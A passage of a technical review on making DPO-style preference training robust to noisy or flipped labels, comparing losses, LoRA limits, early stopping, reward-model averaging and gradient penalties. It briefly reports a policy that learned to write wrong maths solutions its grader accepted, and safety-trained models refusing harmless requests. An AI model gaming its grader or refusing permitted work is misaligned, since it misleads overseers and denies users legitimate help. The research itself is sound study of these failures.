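| 2 | 0.12 | −0.28 | 2.12 |
| 5 | 0.01 | −0.39 | 2.01 |

rDPO pulls harder than DPO on every pair, including the flipped ones. It works because right labels outnumber wrong ones. At the start of training, 60% of the pairs pull one way with weight 2.5 and 40% pull the other way, which leaves a net pull of 0.5, the same as DPO on clean labels. The net pull is 0.1 for DPO on the noisy labels and 0.02 for cDPO. An optimiser like Adam cancels most of this difference in the first steps, when every pair has the same weight. The losses separate later, because rDPO's weight never falls below 2 and cDPO's turns negative.

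The constant pull also means that the corrected loss has no lower bound. As z grows, L(z) approaches zero and −εz/(1 − 2ε) keeps falling, so at ε = 0.4 and z = 10 the loss is about −20. DPO also rewards ever larger margins on a pair with one label, but its gradient shrinks towards zero as the margin grows. If a model can fit each pair separately, rDPO keeps pushing it at nearly full strength towards every label, right or wrong.

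The cancellation between right and wrong labels also gets noisier as the margin z grows in magnitude. Label flips give the corrected loss on one pair a standard deviation of |z|√(ε(1 − ε))/(1 − 2ε), which is about 0.4|z| at ε = 0.1 and 2.4|z| at ε = 0.4.

### The error bound and the cost in data

To rule out runaway margins, Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the policy's weights and outputs stay within fixed bounds. Their clearest result is for policies that are linear in fixed features, as when training changes only a language model's last layer. If the training pairs cover every direction of the feature space, the distance between the learned weights and the best ones is at most of order

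(1 / (γβ(1 − 2ε))) · √(d/n),

where d is the number of trained weights, n is the number of pairs, and γ is the smallest slope that σ can have within the bounds. The policy's shortfall in reward has the same order, multiplied by a factor for how well the reference model's answers cover the features. If the pairs leave some directions uncovered, the shortfall has a further term that shrinks only as n^(−1/4).

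The rDPO correction restores the average signal but not the information lost to label flips, so rDPO on noisy labels needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO on clean labels to reach a given accuracy. This factor, which also appears in the analysis of early training, is about 1.6 at a flip rate of 10% and 25 at 40%.

The constant γ makes the bound very loose for real models. If margins can reach z = 10, γ is about 1/22,000. When the features also change during training, as they usually do in fine-tuning, the bound keeps a term that more data doesn't remove.

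### Film reviews with 40% flips

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses on writing positive film reviews. They used the first 20 tokens of IMDb reviews as prompts and had GPT-2-large, already fine-tuned on such reviews, write four continuations of each, giving six pairs per prompt. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, between 0 and 1. They kept only pairs with a reward gap above 0.1, which left 10,000 for training and 2,000 for evaluation, and flipped each label with probability 40%. Training ran for 1,000 steps of 16 pairs, or 1.6 passes through the data.

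The last column of the table is calculated from the formulas, not measured. It gives the margin z at which each loss is lowest on average when 60% of the labels favour the better answer, assuming cDPO and rDPO both used ε = 0.4.

| Loss | Reward, 200 steps | Reward, 400 steps | Reward, 1,000 steps | Average target z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | no limit |
| SLiC | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
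| DPO | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| cDPO | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| IPO | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.10 |

DPO trained on clean labels also reached 0.99. Scores for the other losses varied between reviews about as much as they would if every review were clearly positive or clearly negative, so DPO's 0.88 probably means that about one review in eight was negative.

Apart from a difference of 0.01 between cDPO and IPO, the final rewards follow the order of the targets. This suggests that some policies did worse because they had moved less far from the reference model. On this task a policy gains by moving as far as it can, because one answer in each pair is always better and the classifier scores only sentiment. An overtrained policy that wrote dull or repetitive praise would not score lower for it.

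The size of the target can't be the whole explanation, though. Lowering β also raises DPO's target margin, but Wu and colleagues found that this did not restore performance on a similar task with 40% of labels flipped. DPO's dip to 0.72 after 400 steps also looks more like an effect of conflicting labels than of a low target.

### Why smoothing helped a reward model

The same study trained reward models on the flipped labels and then trained policies against them with PPO. The policy reached 0.78 with the plain loss, 0.87 with the smoothed loss and 0.94 with the corrected loss, compared with 0.99 for clean labels. Smoothing helped in this pipeline, although it had done worse than plain DPO when applied directly to the policy. Wang and colleagues also found the smoothed loss better than the plain one for training reward models on noisy preferences.

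This is probably because the stopping point limits the policy's own margin in cDPO, but limits the score gap in a reward model. The limit on the score gap prevents a memorised error from producing a very large false reward, but PPO still raises the score as far as the KL penalty allows, and can move the policy a long way even if the scores are close together. Smaller gaps make a given β more restrictive, but PPO implementations often rescale rewards or the quantities computed from them, which would offset this.

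This explanation fits the results, but none of these studies tested it. Chowdhury and colleagues report spreads across generated reviews rather than training runs, so it is hard to say how much of the nine-point gain from smoothing would recur in a new run.

### Dialogue and summaries

To test on real label errors, Chowdhury and colleagues used HH-RLHF without adding flips. They tried rDPO with ε from 0.1 to 0.4, found the best held-out accuracy at 0.1, and then used the same value for cDPO. They measured how much each method improved on the starting model's win rate against the preferred answers in the dataset. The judge was Llama-2-13B-chat for the GPT-2-large policies and GPT-4 for the Llama-2-7B policies.

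| Loss | Improvement, GPT-2-large | Improvement, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.2% | 45.8% |
| cDPO, ε = 0.1 | 18.3% | 39.2% |
| rDPO, ε = 0.1 | 24.3% | 51.2% |

The methods rank in the same order as on the film reviews, but rDPO's lead is smaller. The comparison slightly favours rDPO, since the researchers chose ε for it. The best ε is well below the 25% of wrong labels that other studies estimate for this dataset. Accuracy is a poor basis for choosing ε, because the right ε mainly changes the size of the margins.

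Liang and colleagues ran all four losses on Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B with two dialogue datasets and one of Reddit summaries. Averaged over these six settings, the win rates were:

| Labels flipped | DPO | IPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65.3 | 64.2 | 59.9 | 63.4 |
| 20% | 59.3 | 60.9 | 55.9 | 60.5 |
| 40% | 55.3 | 56.8 | 52.6 | 59.0 |

With 40% flips, rDPO beat DPO in all six settings, by 0.5 to 10.8 points, but with no added flips it lost in all six. rDPO is identical to DPO at ε = 0, so it must have been correcting for more flips than the data contained. These results are much weaker than rDPO's near-perfect recovery on film reviews. Smoothing affected the two models differently, which the averages don't show. At 40% flips, cDPO beat DPO on all three datasets with Llama-2-7B but lost on all three with Mistral-7B, once by 24 points.

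Correction can help for reasons unrelated to noise. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* reports that rDPO beat DPO when a privacy mechanism flipped labels at a known rate. rDPO also beat plain DPO when the researchers flipped about 27% of labels that needed no protection and then applied the correction. They compare the effect to label smoothing and suspect that the injected noise limits overoptimisation. The correction also adds 0.58 to every gradient weight at that flip rate, so the gain may instead come from training the policy harder.

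### When the guess of ε is wrong

rDPO is unbiased only if the assumed flip rate, ε̂, equals the true one. With many labels per pair and an observed win probability q, the corrected loss has its minimum at

σ(z) = (q − ε̂)/(1 − 2ε̂).

If the true flip rate is 20%, the model ends up with these win probabilities:

| True win probability | ε̂ = 0 (DPO) | ε̂ = 10% | ε̂ = 20% | ε̂ = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
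| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.575 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.90 | no minimum |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.99 | no minimum |

Underestimating the error rate is fairly safe, because the result lies between plain DPO and the truth. Overestimating it can leave the loss with no minimum, because the minimum would require a probability above 1. This happens once ε̂ passes 26% for a 90% preference, or 20.6% for a 99% preference. Errors that fall mostly on close pairs cause the same problem even when the average rate is right, because the clear pairs then have fewer flips than the correction assumes. If some of the assumed errors are real disagreement, the correction removes that too.

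A wrong ε harms cDPO less, since its optimum stays finite for any ε between 0 and ½. Liang and colleagues point out, however, that cDPO has the same optimum on noisy and clean labels only at ε = ½, where z = 0 and the policy learns nothing.

Published comparisons tend to give rDPO the true noise rate instead of making it work with an estimate. For example, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) sets ε̂ to 0.3 when an attacker has flipped 30% of the labels, and to 0 when there is no attack. In practice, finding out which case applies is much of the developer's problem.

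### Smoothing rates that vary between pairs

A single ε treats a label on two nearly equal answers like a label on a safe and a dangerous one. Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, derive a separate rate for each pair. If people prefer one answer with probability q, the gradient from a single label is an estimate of the average gradient over all labels. Without smoothing the estimate is right on average but varies from label to label. At a rate of ½ it doesn't vary at all, because it ignores the label. The rate with the smallest expected squared error is

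2q(1 − q),

which is 0.18 for a 90% preference and 0.48 for a 60% preference. Under a different measure of error, the best rate is the smaller of q and 1 − q. In simulated regressions where q was known, this second rule gave a lower average loss on test data than no smoothing.

Since q is unknown in practice, confidence-aware label smoothing estimates it from how often the labels contradict the model's predictions. It groups pairs by the model's confidence and keeps a running share of contradicted predictions for each group. The group's smoothing rate is that share blended with a starting value. For example, if labels have contradicted a quarter of the predictions made with about 80% confidence, the next pair in that group gets a rate of about 25%. The method needs almost no extra computation because training already produces these predictions.

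At the optimum, the model's preference probability is closer to ½ than the true one. For a true preference p above ½, the model learns 1 − 2p + 2p², so 90% becomes 82% and 60% becomes 52%. On Zephyr-7B and StarChat2-15B, GPT-4 and a reward model both rated this method above DPO with a fixed smoothing rate. Huang, Sharma and Mao did not flip any labels, so the result supports varying the rate but is little evidence of how the method performs under heavy noise.

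*When Human Preferences Flip* estimates a separate flip probability for each preference pair. A pair with an estimate of 50% has no effect on training. Above 50%, the gradient can reverse so that the policy learns the opposite of the label, which helps only if the estimates are accurate.

### ROPO's noise-tolerant loss

Liang and colleagues avoid the need for a flip rate by adding a term that random flips can't distort. The term is σ(−z), the probability that the model assigns to the label being wrong. Because σ(−z) and σ(z) add up to 1, its average over flips is

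(1 − ε)σ(−z) + εσ(z) = (1 − 2ε)σ(−z) + ε.

Flips rescale the term and add a constant, so the minimum stays where it was for any ε below ½. The full loss in their method, ROPO (robust preference optimisation), combines it with DPO:

(4α/(1 + α)²) · [L(z) + ασ(−z)],

with α = 14 in most experiments. The gradient weight is about 1 when z is near 0, and falls to about 0.3 at z = −4, where the policy strongly contradicts the label. DPO's weight there is 0.98. Dr. DPO, described earlier, also gives such pairs less weight.

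The drawback of σ(−z) is that its optimum gives probability 1 to whichever answer most people prefer, even if only 51% do. Liang and colleagues keep a small share of the DPO loss in their objective partly for this reason, noting that softer probabilities may protect minorities.

The σ(−z) term also makes wrong labels easier to find. It reliably separates clean from flipped pairs when the model's probabilities are within 50 percentage points of their optimal values, whereas DPO's loss does so only when the model is very close to its optimum. In an experiment on Reddit summaries, 60% of the pairs in the top fifth by ROPO loss had flipped labels, compared with about 34% in the top fifth by DPO loss. ROPO discards its top fifth and trains again, replacing some of the discarded pairs with new ones built from the model's own answers.

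Tests on Mistral-7B with UltraFeedback separate these steps:

| Method | 0% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| ROPO's loss alone | 89.2 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| With filtering | 89.4 | 88.2 | 88.1 |
| With filtering and new pairs | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

Using the loss alone lowers the score by 1.4 points on the original labels but raises it by 3.7 points at 40% flips, as one would expect of a method that resists noise. The complete method's lead is less clear evidence of noise resistance, because much of it comes from the summaries, where the method was already at least 16 points ahead of DPO with no added flips. Across the same six settings, the complete method averaged 74.9% with no added flips and 73.0% with 40%.

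### DPO-PRO's penalty on overconfidence

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, assume that each pair comes with an estimated win probability q instead of a single label. Their method, DPO-PRO, trains against the worst probability p that satisfies

(p − q)² ≤ ρq(1 − q),

where ρ sets how far the estimate might be off. This worst case always contradicts the policy's current preference. The result is equivalent to the ordinary DPO loss plus a penalty of about √(ρq(1 − q)) · |z|, with a cap that keeps p between 0 and 1. For ρ = 0.1, the factor in front of |z| is 0.16 at q = 0.5, 0.09 at 0.9 and 0.03 at 0.99, so the penalty discourages confidence mainly where people are divided. For preferences between about 35% and 65% it outweighs the signal entirely and holds the margin at zero.

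With ordinary labels, q is 0 or 1, so the penalty vanishes and DPO-PRO becomes plain DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest smoothing the labels first. When the policy's ranking of a pair agrees with the label, DPO-PRO then amounts to heavier smoothing. For example, with ρ = 0.1, a smoothing rate of 10% becomes 19.5%.

They tested DPO-PRO with a 3-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, moving every preference probability towards its opposite by a noise level of 0%, 30% or 60%. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, DPO had a win rate of 43.8% without noise and 36.2% at 30% noise, slightly above DPO-PRO's best results of 43.2% and 35.2%. At 60% noise, DPO-PRO had the higher win rate, 29.0% against 27.0%. The data favour the worse answer on average at that level, so a method that learns less from them should do better.

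In a second experiment, models wrote reward functions for allocating phone calls in a maternal health programme. When noise increased from zero to 30%, DPO's win rate fell from 55.0% to 45.0%, while DPO-PRO's rose from 35.3% to 63.9%. This rise is hard to explain except by chance or an unstable measure.

### The 2026 comparison in CompassDPO

*CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies smoothing only where the policy and the label conflict. After the first 30% of training, it mixes the reversed loss into the pairs in each batch whose labels the policy most strongly contradicts, keeping the average mixing weight across the batch at or below 0.3. It also pulls the highest losses in the batch down towards a threshold.

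They flipped 0 to 30% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety judgements, and trained Pythia-2.8B for one epoch. GPT-4.1 mini judged how often the policy's answer was safer than the dataset's preferred answer, and a separate classifier counted unsafe answers.

| Method | Safer, 0% flipped | Safer, 30% flipped | Unsafe, 0% flipped | Unsafe, 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2% | 41.8% | 57.1% | 69.1% |
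| IPO | 45.3% | 42.2% | 61.7% | 68.8% |
| cDPO | 45.3% | 42.7% | 60.3% | 71.3% |
| rDPO | 46.5% | 43.0% | 57.8% | 65.7% |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4% | 52.9% | 17.0% | 32.0% |
| CompassDPO | 59.9% | 55.1% | 13.0% | 22.1% |

Smoothing and correction barely improved on DPO at any flip rate. Dr. DPO and CompassDPO did far better, but they had most of their lead even without flipped labels. The untrained model scored 40.2% on the first measure, so one epoch of DPO had hardly changed it.

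On larger models with no added flips, the losses differed more. For Llama-3-8B, 82.1% of rDPO's answers were safer than the dataset's, compared with 69.2% for DPO and 59.5% for cDPO. Label noise is an unlikely cause, since Cleanlab flagged only 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF. The order again matches how strongly each loss pushes on each pair in runs of equal length, with rDPO strongest and cDPO weakest.

Training a model harder towards safety labels can also make it refuse too much. On Llama-3.2-3B, every trained model refused many harmless requests that sounded dangerous. The CompassDPO model refused more of them than the DPO model, and the Dr. DPO model refused even more.

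## Limits on how far the weights can move

Developers can also keep the loss unchanged and limit how far fine-tuning moves the weights. They often use such limits for other reasons: LoRA saves memory, early stopping saves time, and weight decay is a routine optimiser setting. None of these methods requires an estimate of the flip rate, but they can still keep a model from memorising wrong labels, because fitting an isolated error requires its own change to the weights, while a single change can fit many labels that agree with one another.

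### The price of fitting one label

The simplest limit is a squared penalty on the distance between the trained weights θ and the starting weights θ₀. It adds this term to the loss:

(λ/2) · ‖θ − θ₀‖².

For small changes, a pair's margin h grows in proportion to how far the weights move along one direction, the gradient g of h. Suppose no other pair in the data pulls along that direction. Setting the derivative of the penalised DPO loss to zero then gives

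z = m · σ(−z), where m = β²‖g‖²/λ.

This has a finite solution, so the penalty gives even a single label a stopping point. Now suppose that 100 similar pairs share the direction and 20 of them have wrong labels. One movement of the weights serves all the pairs, and the balance becomes

z = 100m · (0.8 − σ(z)),

where z is the scaled margin in favour of the better answer. The table gives the resulting probabilities, which all start at 50%.

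| m | Isolated wrong label: probability of the worse answer | 100 similar pairs, 20 wrong: probability of the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| no penalty | 100% | 80% |
| 10 | 84% | 80% |
| 1 | 60% | 79% |
| 0.1 | 51% | 71% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 56% |

At m = 0.1 the penalty removes almost all of the isolated error but keeps most of the shared pattern. At m = 0.01 it removes most of the shared pattern too. Real pairs overlap partly, so most fall between the isolated error and the shared pattern.

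The penalty also reduces the effect of isolated correct labels, such as one that rightly favours an unusual refusal. If all 100 labels are wrong in the same way, the model learns the error as a pattern. Raising β weakens the penalty relative to the labels because m is proportional to β², so going from β = 0.1 to 0.5 makes m 25 times as large.

### Weight decay

Weight decay multiplies every trained weight by 1 − αλ at each step, where α is the learning rate and λ now stands for the decay setting. In full fine-tuning, it pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards the reference model, so it slowly shrinks what the model learned in pretraining along with the changes learned from the labels. LoRA trains two small matrices and adds their product to the frozen original weights. Shrinking these matrices to zero restores the original model, so decay in LoRA works much like a penalty on distance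 from the original model.

At common settings, weight decay is far too weak to stop a model from fitting a label. The DPO runs in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* used LoRA with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a weight decay of 0.01. At these settings, decay shrinks a weight by one part in ten million per step, or by 0.01% over 1,000 steps. AdamW, their optimiser, can move a weight by about 10⁻⁵ per step if its gradients keep the same sign. A weight that has reached 0.01 in this way loses 10⁻⁹ per step to decay, a ten-thousandth of what a full step adds.

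Ran, He and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-Leak*, measured memorisation with attacks that try to identify a model's training examples. They used LoRA to fine-tune three language models on news articles, assistant conversations and medical questions, with settings meant to prevent overfitting. For Llama-2, the attacks ranked a training example above an unseen one 72 to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They tested dropout, weight decay and differential privacy as defences, and only dropout weakened the attacks while keeping the model useful. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with noisy preferences, however, more dropout lowered the win rate.

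These attacks detect that a model has seen a text, which is related to having learned a wrong label but not the same. Ran and colleagues strengthened their attacks by comparing the fine-tuned model's loss on a text with the pretrained model's. DPO's log-ratio is nearly the same comparison, with the reference model in place of the pretrained one.

### How much LoRA can memorise

Steele (2026), in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, argues that LoRA resists wrong labels because it has too few free parameters to memorise them. LoRA writes the change to a d by k weight matrix as BA, where B is d by r and A is r by k. Together they contain r(d + k) numbers, but r² of these are redundant, because BM and M⁻¹A have the same product as B and A for any invertible r by r matrix M. A rank-r change therefore has

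r(d + k − r)

degrees of freedom. Once the number of training examples exceeds this figure, there are some ways of labelling them that no rank-r change can fit.

With d = k = 4096 and r = 8, the formula gives 8 × 8,184 = 65,472 degrees of freedom, compared with 16.8 million for the full matrix. An adapter on a single matrix therefore couldn't fit every possible labelling of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF. But developers adapt many matrices at once, so this limit doesn't restrict the fit on a typical preference dataset. A model with 32 layers has 64 query and value matrices. If all of them are this size, rank 8 gives 4.2 million degrees of freedom, or about 26 per pair, and even rank 1 gives 524,224, or about three per pair.

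Steele points out that LoRA may be unable to memorise a dataset even if it is below the limit. In practice LoRA fits preference labels well. Verhoeven and colleagues used it to train 1-billion-parameter reward models on datasets of 57,900 and 137,000 pairs, and the trained models gave the labelled winner a high probability in most of their training pairs. For many of these pairs, copies of the model that were not trained on them did the same, so memorisation does not explain all of the fit.

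A second theorem splits the expected error into three parts, up to constant factors:

r^(−2a) + rd/n + εrd/n.

The first part is the error from what a low rank cannot represent, and a larger a means that a low rank suffices. The other parts are ordinary sampling error and the extra error from wrong labels. The best rank is proportional to (n/(d(1 + ε)))^(1/(2a+1)). Steele concludes that developers should use a lower rank when they suspect noise, but the formula implies a very small reduction. With a = 1, going from clean labels to 40% noise lowers the best rank by 11%, for example from 8 to about 7.

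Steele's language experiments used DistilBERT, a small text classifier, on news topics (AG News) and film reviews (IMDB), with 20 to 40% of labels changed at random. With 30% noise, plain LoRA training reached 91.5% accuracy on AG News and 88.0% on IMDB. Label smoothing changed these figures by at most 0.1 points. Steele also proposes RACT, which trains a rank-4 and a rank-16 adapter and flags the examples that only the larger one fits. On AG News, it found 91% of the wrong labels, and 91% of the examples it flagged were mislabelled. RACT was no more accurate than plain training, and its accuracy fell only from 91.5% to 90.9% as noise rose from 20% to 40%.

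These results are weak evidence about preference training. Steele did not run full fine-tuning for comparison, so the robustness may come from the task and not from LoRA. AG News has four topics, so with 40% noise the right topic still gets 60% of the labels and each wrong one gets about 13%. A preference pair has only two possible labels, so when 40% are flipped, the right one gets 60% and the wrong one gets 40%.

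DistilBERT is also small enough for the capacity limit to matter. Rank-4 updates to its twelve query and value matrices have 73,536 degrees of freedom, while the standard AG News training set has 120,000 articles. So adapters of rank 2 and 4 could not fit all the noisy labels in 50 passes through the data, while ranks 32 and 64 came close even with 40% noise. The same ranks would provide far more degrees of freedom in a model with billions of parameters.

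*Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (Wang and Li, 2025) provides better evidence that LoRA memorises less. Wang and Li fine-tuned GPT-2 models of four sizes on scientific papers for ten epochs, sampled 1,000 texts from each model and checked them for plagiarism from the training data. When every training text appeared 20 times, more than half of the samples from the fully fine-tuned small model contained paraphrased training text. With LoRA at rank 16, the rate stayed near zero. But reproducing a passage takes many correct predictions in a row, whereas a wrong preference label only has to shift the relative probability of two answers. Ran and colleagues' attacks detect such small shifts, which may be why they succeed against LoRA.

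### Low rank without a penalty

A low rank limits the number of directions in which a matrix can change, but not how far it can move along them. Li and Wagle (2026) found that low-rank fine-tuning still needed a KL penalty. In *LLM-as-Jev*, they fine-tuned two Qwen models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, to choose from a list of numbered options. Their loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the valid choices, so, like DPO's, it doesn't constrain anything else the model might write.

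Li and Wagle therefore added KL penalties that hold the remaining probabilities near those of the original model. Without them, the 4-billion-parameter model wrote extra text after its choice on 69 of 231 test questions, and the smaller model sometimes fell into endless loops in conversation. Benchmark scores hardly changed, so they didn't reveal these failures. Training with LoRA instead of updating all the weights didn't prevent them. At the strongest penalty, no output of the larger model broke the format, and its LoRA version chose correctly 84.0% of the time, compared with 80.1% after full fine-tuning and 81.4% before any fine-tuning. The training data were human-annotated examples without added noise, so these results concern drift in general, not the effect of wrong labels.

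### When to stop

With a squared loss such as IPO's, plain gradient descent closes a fraction 1 − e^(−st) of the distance to the target along a given direction after time t, where s is the strength of the pull in that direction. Suppose again that 100 similar pairs pull in the same direction. By the time an isolated pair has closed 10% of its distance, the group has closed more than 99.99%. A model can therefore learn the common patterns well before it memorises the exceptions, and early stopping aims to end training between the two.

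Steele derives a time for the switch between these phases in LoRA:

t* ∝ log(1/ε) / (learning rate × σ_r),

where σ_r is the strength of the weakest clean pattern that the adapter can represent. Before half of t*, training mostly reduces the loss on correctly labelled examples, and after twice t* it mostly fits the wrong ones. Doubling the noise from 20% to 40% makes t* 43% shorter. In a test on AG News with rank 8 and 30% noise, the loss on correct labels fell first, while the loss on wrong labels levelled off for a while before it fell. Higher ranks brought the switch forward.

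The derivation assumes that the model stays near its starting point and that wrong labels push the weights in unrelated directions. Im and Li's guarantee for short training depends on similar conditions. If the wrong labels share a pattern, the model may learn them early.

Even if there is a good time to stop training, developers have to recognise it. They usually keep the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* compared this rule with win rates on 805 prompts, measured after every epoch. For every base model, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for the first few epochs and then fell sharply. The checkpoint with the lowest loss did not have the highest win rate, and higher losses went with better win rates.

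These runs combined LoRA at rank 16, 5% dropout, weight decay and a β of 0.1, which together did not prevent overoptimisation. The preference data had no added label flips, and the runs used a single random seed.

The finding is consistent with the claim that models learn clean patterns first, because the held-out loss measures confidence as well as how the policy ranks each pair. Suppose a policy agrees with 80% of held-out labels and has a scaled margin of the same size on every pair. Its average loss is 0.50 when that size is 1.39 and 1.01 when it is 5, although the rankings are the same. The rule would discard the more confident policy even if it writes better answers.

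Wrong labels in the held-out data make the rule stop even sooner. For a policy that ranks 90% of pairs correctly, flipping 20% of the held-out labels roughly halves the margin that minimises the held-out loss, just as flips in the training data shrink the target margin. Choosing checkpoints by win rate avoids this problem, but requires generating and judging answers from each checkpoint.

### Averaging reward models

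Averaging the weights of several training runs removes some of what each run memorised on its own. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) applied this in *WARM* to reward models for summaries of Reddit posts. They trained several models from the same pretrained network, with different data orders, learning rates and dropout rates, and averaged the weights into a single model. The usual alternative is an ensemble, which keeps all the models and averages their scores.

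To test the effect of noise, 25% of the training labels were swapped. Two separately trained models, and mixtures of them, agreed with 45 to 49% of the swapped labels and about 90% of the others. Their accuracy on held-out pairs was about 77%, so a model that had memorised nothing should have agreed with only about 23% of the swapped labels. Averaging the models' weights lowered agreement with the swapped labels more than averaging their scores did. It also did slightly worse on the correct training labels and slightly better on summaries from new sources. The differences were a few percentage points at most.

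Ramé and colleagues explain this with a simplified two-layer model in which one layer detects a feature and the other turns it into a score. If only one of six runs has learned a feature, averaging the scores leaves it with 1/6 of its influence. Averaging the weights divides both layers' contributions by six, which leaves 1/36. A feature that all six runs have learned keeps its full influence either way. More generally, if each run learns a feature with probability p, the feature keeps a fraction p of its influence when the scores of many runs are averaged, and p² when their weights are averaged. Different runs tend to memorise wrong labels through different features, so averaging suppresses those features. It would not remove a preference for long answers that every run learned from the labels.

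With 25% of the labels swapped, a policy trained against an average of six reward models also scored higher on a larger reward model than policies trained against any single model or a two-model ensemble. The best-known result, a 79.4% win rate against a policy trained with a single reward model, comes from the experiments without swapped labels. Averaging checkpoints from one run took less compute but gained less because the checkpoints were too similar. The experiments used small PaLM models and labels from another AI model, and the test with swapped labels is now mainly of historical interest.

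PEPO, the method proposed in the study of DPO checkpoints, trains two to four LoRA policies on separate parts of the data. It gives each possible next token the lowest probability that any policy assigns, then rescales these probabilities so that they sum to one. A wrong label appears in only one part of the data, so the other policies can limit the probability of a bad answer that the label promotes, but they cannot restore a good answer that it suppresses. For example, suppose there are two answers with equal reference probabilities, and a wrong label leads one policy to give the better answer 10% while a second policy still gives it 50%. Applying the rule to whole answers gives the better one 17%, whereas a plain average would give it 30%.

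### Gradient penalties and reference resets

A policy can also avoid errors in a reward model by staying away from narrow peaks in the reward. The true quality of an answer shouldn't change much with a small change in wording, so a sharp rise in the learned reward is probably a mistake. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues use this idea to replace the KL penalty. They maximise

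J(θ) − γ‖∇J(θ)‖²,

where J is the policy's average reward and γ the strength of the penalty. The gradient is small where the reward is nearly flat, so the penalty favours broad peaks. To estimate its effect, the method computes the gradient twice, once at the current weights and once a small step further along the gradient. In one of their experiments this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the answers took 7.4 seconds anyway.

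Ackermann and colleagues tested the method with Qwen 2.5 models and a reward model trained on the judgements of GPT-4.1 nano. The same judge then compared the policies' answers with reference answers. They tuned the strength of every regulariser and chose when to stop based on the win rate during training.

| Method | Win rate, 0.5B | Win rate, 1.5B | Win rate, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
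| No regulariser | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The advantage was larger when a 1.5-billion-parameter language model graded solutions to school maths problems. Without a regulariser, a policy of the same size learned to produce wrong solutions that the grader marked as correct, and its true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. Accuracy reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with the gradient penalty.

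The resets in the table periodically replace the reference model with the current policy, so the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves in each stage but not over the whole of training. By the formula for π*, i stages multiply each answer's probability by a factor proportional to exp(ir/β), the same as a single stage with β/i. A smaller β would therefore work as well as resets if distance were all that mattered.

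Ackermann and colleagues found that resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, as judged by a larger reward model, and that no fixed β matched them. They attribute the difference to the long stages, in which the reward stops rising, the gradient then shrinks, and the policy settles where the reward model is more accurate. Resets also added 16 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model but nothing for the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

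None of these experiments flipped labels. The closest test of noise repeated the 1.5-billion-parameter experiment with different starting policies and reward models. The gradient penalty had its clearest lead when the reward model was less accurate, while resets did slightly better with the most accurate one.

A reward model that has memorised an isolated wrong label could well have a narrow peak around the worse answer, and the gradient penalty should help against that. A bias shared by many labels is more likely to raise the reward over a broad region. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the penalty could then steer the policy towards the error, because the penalty favours flat peaks whether or not they are correct. Resets changed DPO's win rate by less than two points, up or down, on all four models. Ackermann and colleagues suspect this is because DPO has no separate reward model whose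 peaks a policy could exploit.

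## Errors that follow a pattern

Weight limits, early stopping and model averaging give little protection against systematic errors, because the wrong labels are consistent with one another. The model learns such an error like any other pattern, and more data only makes it learn the error more precisely.

### A preference for longer answers

If annotators choose the longer answer in 70% of pairs whose answers are equally good, a Bradley–Terry model gives the longer answer a reward that is higher by log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. If the annotators made only random errors, the longer answer would win half of these pairs on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points in a sample of 100 pairs and 0.5 points in 10,000. With the bias, the longer answer's share of wins approaches 70% as the sample grows.

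When the answers also differ in quality, the rewards for quality and length add together. Suppose people who ignored length would prefer one answer 60% of the time, a reward gap of 0.41. That answer wins 78% of the labels if it is the longer one and only 39% if it is the shorter one. In the second case most labels favour the worse answer, which random flips cannot cause at any rate below 50%. Length bias causes it whenever the better answer is shorter and people who ignored length would prefer it less than 70% of the time.

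A KL penalty divides every reward gap by β, so it shrinks the preferences for length and quality by the same factor. The table gives the optimal policy's probabilities for two answers that start out equally likely.

| β | Equal quality: longer answer | Equal length: better answer | Better answer is shorter: better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 98% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 69% | 29% |
| 1 | 70% | 60% | 39% |
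| 5 | 54% | 52% | 48% |

In log-odds, the length preference is 2.1 times the quality preference in every row. A noise-corrected loss, which assumes that all pairs flip at the same rate, makes the bias worse. With ε = 20%, it raises the 70% to 83%.

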